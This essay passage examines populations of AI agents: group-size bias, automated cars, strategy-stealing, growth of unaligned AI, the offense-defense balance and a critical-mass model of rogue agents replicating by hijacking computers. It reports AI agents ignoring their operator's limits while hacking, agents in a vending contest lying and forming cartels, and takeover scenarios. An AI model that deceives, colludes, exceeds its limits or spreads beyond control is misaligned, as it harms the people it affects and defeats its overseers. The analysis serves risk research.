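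Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the naming game to study the effects of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They first measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups of two or more agents. The largest groups had a million agents, according to Quadir, who announced the study's publication in *PNAS* for City St George's, University of London.

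Larger groups were more predictable. Copies of GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as group size increased, the chance that they settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The outcome became certain with only two agents for one combination of model and words, and with about 10,000 for another.

The difference comes from chance. If 24 agents each pick one of two words at random, the split typically misses 50–50 by about ten percentage points, and the agents may build on that early lead. With 10,000 agents, the split typically misses by only half a point, so the outcome depends instead on the models' slight tendency to respond more strongly to one word than the other.

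Group size could also reverse a result. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more mostly settled on "gay". A developer who tested groups of four would have seen no reversal. This does not mean that large groups are less safe in general. Quadir notes that bias in these experiments is a mismatch between what agents choose alone and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. If large groups favour the safe convention, adding copies of the agent makes the safe outcome more certain.

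In another experiment, some groups were too large to agree. In a study that ScienceAlert describes, De Marzo and others let agents see everyone else's choice between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing. Groups of Llama 3 70B could reach consensus only up to about 30 agents, and groups of GPT-4o up to about 80. The estimated limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so newer ones may have no practical limit. Whether that is good for safety depends on what they agree on. A population too large to reach consensus can't adopt a shared convention, whether harmful or protective.

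Later experiments by De Marzo and colleagues on newer models, with 20 to 500 agents, suggest that large groups may also get trapped more easily in an opinion that their members are biased against. As groups grew, the majority's pull (β) stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' bias tended to shrink. At β = 2, a group can get trapped only if the bias is below about 0.27, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 as the group grew would make trapping possible.

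None of these experiments shows what happens when copies of one model are mixed with other models, which Flint and colleagues propose testing next. The results so far support testing a population of copies at the size it will have in use, but they do not identify a safe share.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Different problems arise when the agents behave well and people know it. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball treats a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken, in which the player who gives way loses. Today most pedestrians wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. If nearly all cars are automated and certain to stop, pedestrians can step out whenever a car has room to brake.

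A simple version of the game shows how this depends on the share of automated cars. Let g be what a pedestrian gains by not waiting, L the loss from being hit, and q the chance that a human driver fails to stop. Automated cars make up a share p of traffic and always stop. A pedestrian who cannot tell the cars apart gains by stepping out if

g > (1 − p)qL.

Suppose one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, and being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting. Stepping out is then worth the risk only when p is above 90%. Below that share, everyone waits and nobody gets hit. Just above it, everyone steps out, and a car hits a pedestrian about once in 10,000 crossings. The risk falls to one in 20,000 at a share of 95% and disappears at 100%. Replacing dangerous drivers with perfectly safe ones can therefore make the crossing more dangerous, because pedestrians stop guarding against the dangerous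 drivers who remain. In reality, some people are in more of a hurry than others, so the risk would rise over a range of shares instead of all at once.

The 90% threshold exists only because the pedestrian is unsure whether the approaching car is automated. According to Millard-Ball, as reported in The Drive, this uncertainty may make people wait while automated cars are still being introduced. Someone who recognises a robotaxi by its sensors can step in front of it whatever share of cars is automated, and still wait for human drivers.

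The main drawback may then be delay. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model implies that cautious cars would be slow in cities, which might put off buyers. It also suggests that city neighbourhoods might become better places to walk, so some people would not see the slower cars as a failure.

Experiments with money at stake show that many people are willing to exploit a cooperative machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, yet cooperated with them less. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played two of the same games. In one game, the first player could trust the second with a choice between 70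 points each and 100 points for the second player alone. Across the two games, Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

Cooperation rates do not always show the effect. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found that people cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI agents 49% of the time, a difference that may be due to chance. However, people who refused to cooperate were more likely to be trying to exploit their partner when that partner was an AI agent. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

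The two studies by Karpus and colleagues measured how people treat one partner in a single game, not how exploitation changes with the share of AI agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model closer to that question, in which individuals who adapt become less cooperative when they regard the autonomous agents around them as cooperative enough. According to the review, exploiting AI systems may become normal if rules require those systems to cooperate with every user.

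Robotaxis provide little direct evidence so far that drivers take advantage of automated cars. Waymo lists "erratic behavior by other drivers" among the possible reasons for its stops during the power cut, but gives no count and does not say whether anyone was taking advantage of its cars. The best hint that drivers may do so still comes from the Penn State simulator, where aggressive drivers became more assertive as the share of automated cars rose.

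### Different software, the same rules of the road

Diversity would not prevent exploitation, because exploitation, unlike shared failures and crowding, comes from the agents' good behaviour rather than their similarity. If all cars yield, pedestrians can exploit cars from ten different makers as easily as ten copies of one car. Adding a few cars that refuse to stop might deter pedestrians, but only by putting them in danger. Penalties are a better answer. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. A city could, for example, fine drivers who cut in front of robotaxis, using footage from the robotaxis' cameras as evidence.

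To limit shared failures, a city or company would sensibly run no more copies of an agent than it can handle breaking down at once. That favours several suppliers, but if their fleets follow different conventions, as the self-play drivers from separate training runs did, cars from different fleets will have trouble when they meet. If cars meet at random, a 50–50 split between two fleets halves the largest stoppage a single fleet can cause, but it also makes half of all meetings mixed, the highest proportion possible. A 90–10 split makes only 18% of meetings mixed but leaves 90% of the cars exposed to the same fault.

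Suppliers can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on conventions while keeping their software and support separate. Two companies' cars could follow the same rule at traffic lights that have lost power but call on different remote staff, so a backlog at one company would not leave the other's cars waiting.

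## Whether a well-behaved majority can contain the rest

Shared conventions keep well-behaved agents from interfering with one another, but they don't stop an agent that seeks money, computers or power for itself. Here, an AI system is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it want, and unaligned if it pursues aims they would reject. If nearly all the powerful AI systems in a society are aligned, they may be able to hold the others in check, depending on whether the unaligned minority can outgrow them and how much damage it can do before anyone stops it.

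### Stealing the other side's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gives a well-known argument for optimism. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal shares of influence, and people keep 99% on average. They could do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

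The argument assumes that aligned AI is as capable as unaligned AI with the same resources. It also assumes that every strategy open to the unaligned AI has a counterpart that works for people, who don't yet know what they will want in the long run. For that reason, Christiano's assumption concerns flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its owners can put to many uses later. The total amount of influence must also be roughly fixed, because otherwise one party could gain an advantage by destroying what the others have. Finally, holding 99% of the influence has to lead to a good outcome. Wei Dai pointed out in a reply to Christiano that this is a separate claim.

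The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't rely on the first player watching the opponent and copying each move. People would likewise need AI that can find a strategy as good as an unaligned AI's on its own, because if they waited to see what the unaligned AI did, they would be too late to answer a surprise attack.

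Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail. The most basic is that alignment is hard, in which case unaligned AI may think better than any AI people can trust. An unaligned AI could also threaten to kill people, and it might not be fragile enough for them to threaten it in return. People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, though Christiano expects this to give the AI only a one-time advantage. The majority could also shrink without any attack. In the discussion that followed, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

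Dai's main objection is that an AI under human control inherits human mistakes. If a user rejects a subtle plan because they can't understand it, an obedient AI can't use the plan, but an unaligned AI can. Christiano replied that instead of choosing plans themselves, users could ask the AI to gain flexible influence and keep them in control, and let it judge which resources are worth having. Dai and another commenter were still unsure how this would work. It seems to require an AI that can plan beyond its user's understanding while remaining under the user's control, and building one is a large part of the alignment problem. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore better read as a goal for researchers than as a reason to expect safety.

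### A small difference in growth

If the assumption fails slightly, the result depends on whether the unaligned AI gains a one-time advantage or a lasting one. For example, if it doubles its resources once and then grows at the same rate as everyone else, the aligned share falls from 99% to 98% and stays there.

If the unaligned AI's resources instead always grow faster, by g per year with continuous compounding, the aligned share after t years is

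A = 99/(99 + e^(gt)).

| Extra growth per year | Aligned share after 50 years | After 100 years | Years until it falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% | Never |
| 1 percentage point | 98% | 97% | 460 |
| 5 percentage points | 89% | 40% | 92 |
| 10 percentage points | 40% | 0.4% | 46 |

In this model, well-behaved agents eventually lose their majority from any starting share below 100% if the other agents grow faster, and keep it if they don't. A larger starting share only delays the loss. With a 5-point gap in growth rates, a well-behaved share of 99% falls to half in year 92. Starting at 99.9% delays this to year 138, while keeping the 99% start and halving the gap delays it to year 184.

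A gap in growth rates could arise because people want to enjoy their wealth. If all resources earn 20% a year and people spend a quarter of that income, their resources grow by 15% a year, while those of an unaligned AI that reinvests everything grow by 20%. The majority could cancel this advantage by seizing 5% of the unaligned AI's resources each year. The 5-point gap is only an illustration, and a real gap is unlikely to stay constant for a century. People in this example also keep getting richer as their share falls, so the decline itself may do them little harm until the unaligned AI is strong enough to take what they have.

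### Harms that one agent can cause

Many harms are roughly proportional to the share of badly behaved agents. If 1% of the agents that sell things online cheat their customers, about 1% of purchases go wrong, so a large honest majority keeps the damage small.

An engineered pandemic is different because one success harms everyone. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing one. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is 9.5% a year, whether those agents are 1% of a population of one million or 0.1% of ten million. The pⁿ curve applies again, since safety requires all 10,000 to fail.

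Cutting the number of dangerous agents to a tenth reduces the risk to about 1%, and so does making each attack a tenth as likely to succeed. Well-behaved agents that only do their own work do neither, however many there are, so the majority contains this kind of harm only if it finds the dangerous agents or defends their targets.

### Good AI against bad AI

Perrigo asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's top AI scientist, what would happen if someone built an AI to dominate others (*Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*). LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun also assumed that the good systems would be smarter.

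In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defenders could protect themselves with AI somewhat weaker than the attacker's. He was responding to a scenario in which unaligned AI kills most people with a biological weapon. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that stop infections. He would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every attacker. Such protection works whatever share of agents is dangerous.

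In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared in time. But he expects one or two companies to hold most of the power by then, and thinks a defender six months behind would lose. A stronger AI might think of an attack that the defender missed, or sabotage the defences. He would feel better with several companies within three months of the lead, but he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. He thinks it may be tolerable for weaker systems to be unaligned, but not for the strongest ones.

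Others in the same discussion split along similar lines. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, thought a six-month lag was acceptable because an attacker also needs years to build physical infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, asked why, if defence always keeps up, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. Abram Demski doubted that more companies would help much, since they would all train their AI with similar methods and data. If so, a thousand systems could all turn out unaligned for the same reason, leaving no friendly AI to oppose them.

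Most of this disagreement is about capability and timing. A million aligned assistants may matter less than one aligned system that is nearly as capable as the strongest unaligned system and already has the authority to act.

*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* doubts that aligned systems would have that authority. Their owners have to obey the law, so a defensive AI could not enter someone else's computer without permission, while an unaligned AI could break in anyway. Some owners might want their AI to take over, and nobody could legally stop such an AI until it broke the law. But the law also helps defenders, who can openly raise money, hire people and call on the authorities.

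Under what the same essay calls the single domain theorem, if winning in one domain, such as biology or hacking, is enough for a takeover, then one undefended domain defeats the whole defence. This is close to true by definition, but it explains why protections combine differently within a domain and across domains. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of biological attacks together let through one in a thousand. But if the defences of five domains each have an independent 95% chance of holding, all five hold only 77% of the time. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them, but calls these ratings speculative.

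*You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* rejects the idea of an offense-defense balance. It also warns against relying on the usual way of making technology safer, in which engineers release an early version, see what goes wrong and improve it. They can't safely do that with an AI or a virus that could cause a catastrophe on its first release.

### Four days after a patch

The best current evidence comes from computer security, where AI is already used for both attack and defence. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August 2026. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in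 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

The agents used a cheap model that anyone can download, so this attacker did not need the most capable AI. They also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, which means even the attacker did not fully control them. Well-behaved agents elsewhere, however many there were, did not protect a school that had not yet repaired its server.

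How fast victims fix flaws does matter. Suppose half of the organisations that still have a flaw fix it each week. After four days, 67% are still exposed. If AI helped half of them fix it each day instead, only 6% would still be exposed after four days. But quick fixes are not always possible. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, 12 hours before a fix was available.

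Repairs can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google has found an AI tool that makes this comparison and writes attacks, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

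This evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Discovering a flaw helps whoever acts on it first, and prevented attacks rarely make the news. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* expects AI to give average criminals once-rare abilities, but it also expects defenders to benefit and leaves open which side will benefit more. The attacks do show that a capable majority is not enough to contain the rest while many targets remain unprotected.

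Well-behaved agents also don't necessarily intervene. Hundreds of the agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack apparently took no part in it, yet as of August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. These agents may not be representative of well-behaved agents, since they were probably misbehaving already. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests. Still, an agent that refuses to join an attack does not contain it unless it also reports it.

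### A critical number of rogue agents

An unaligned minority might also grow by breaking into computers and using them to run more agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow a model from ecology, where some species die out in small groups but thrive in large ones because their members help each other. Let N be the number of rogue agents. In each period of length τ, they work together on one attempt to gain access to more computers, and the population changes according to

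τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

Here p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in each period, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows on average when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

If each agent worked alone, its chance of success would be the same in a large population as in a small one, so either every population would grow or none would. Agents that share the work can search more possibilities. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises as

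p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ and β measures how much additional agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population,

N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so the critical population is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself, although 500 copies of the same agent could.

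This tipping point is a number of rogue agents, and it doesn't depend on the share of agents that behave well. Five hundred rogue agents are above the threshold whether they are among a thousand well-behaved agents, where they make up a third of the population, or among ten million, where they make up 0.005%. The well-behaved majority matters only if it changes the other quantities, for instance by securing computers (which lowers p) or by finding rogue agents sooner (which raises μ). If each well-behaved agent searched for rogue agents, μ would depend on the number of searchers per rogue agent, and the threshold would then depend partly on the share of agents that behave well.

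Most of the numbers in the example are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of more agents, β | 0.035 | Within the range of 0.025 to 0.069 that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to test results |
| Success rate of 16 agents, p₀ | 10% | Assumed |
| Success rate needed for growth, μ/κ | 20% | Assumed |

Even the evidence for β is thin. Each fit uses three points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, from a test of whether agents can exploit a known software flaw. Nobody measured whether the agents could set up new agents. Over the fitted range of β, with the other values fixed, the critical population ranges from about 88 to about 1,800. It is even more sensitive to how fast rogue agents are removed. If they were removed one and a half times as fast, growth would require a success rate of 30% instead of 20%, and the critical population would rise from 463 to about 21,000.

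Larger groups may also work less efficiently. Crawley and Tanaka calculate that the threshold rises to about 1,700 agents if additional agents increasingly duplicate each other's work. If congestion eventually makes large groups less effective than small ones, the population grows only while it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm found about as many flaws as independent agents that produced the same amount of text. That would count against any special benefit from coordination, but the model depends only on more agents getting more work done.

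The equation also describes averages, but luck matters a great deal when all the agents depend on one attempt. Suppose a success adds one new agent for each existing one, and a fifth of the existing agents disappear in every period. At the threshold, the population has a 20% chance of growing by 80% and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%. The average stays level, but after ten periods the typical population has shrunk to about half its original size, while a few have grown enormously. A population somewhat above 463 would therefore often die out, and one below it could still grow rapidly.

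Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of agent groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring at each step how much more the larger group can do.

### Who could change the mix

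No one knows what share of deployed agents is aligned, and developers publish little that would help estimate it. According to Anderson, the reports developers release with new models contain almost no tests of agents in groups. The exceptions are Vending Bench Arena, a contest in which agents run competing vending businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

An audit would have to be very large to rule out a dangerous minority. If inspectors examined 3,000 randomly chosen agents and found none unaligned, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all agents were unaligned. In a population of ten million, almost 10,000 could still be unaligned. To be equally confident that there were fewer than 463, inspectors would have to examine about 65,000 agents and find none unaligned.

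Even a perfect audit would show only how agents behave under the audit's conditions. The agents in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved while pursuing high scores on a test. Because copies of a model tend to misbehave in the same situations, the aligned share might be close to 100% in ordinary use and far lower during a test like that. Well-behaved agents can also work for an attacker without knowing it. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

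Developers have the most direct control over the share of agents that behave well, because a change in training affects every copy of a new model. In the vending contest, Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, like the one in the attack on the printing software.

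The companies that rent out computers and issue access keys could act against those copies. They can cut off an agent regardless of which AI model it runs, and doing so raises μ in Crawley and Tanaka's model. An agent on a stolen machine is harder to cut off, since the machine's owner may not know it is there.

Governments could let defenders enter such machines. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that perhaps only an official police AI could lawfully act without the owner's consent, and even then only against an AI that was breaking the law. The police AI would itself need to be aligned, since otherwise an unaligned AI would have police powers. Governments can also block a dangerous project before anyone releases the AI, if they have enough political support. Kokotajlo favours international control over the development of the most powerful systems, which he thinks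 could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.
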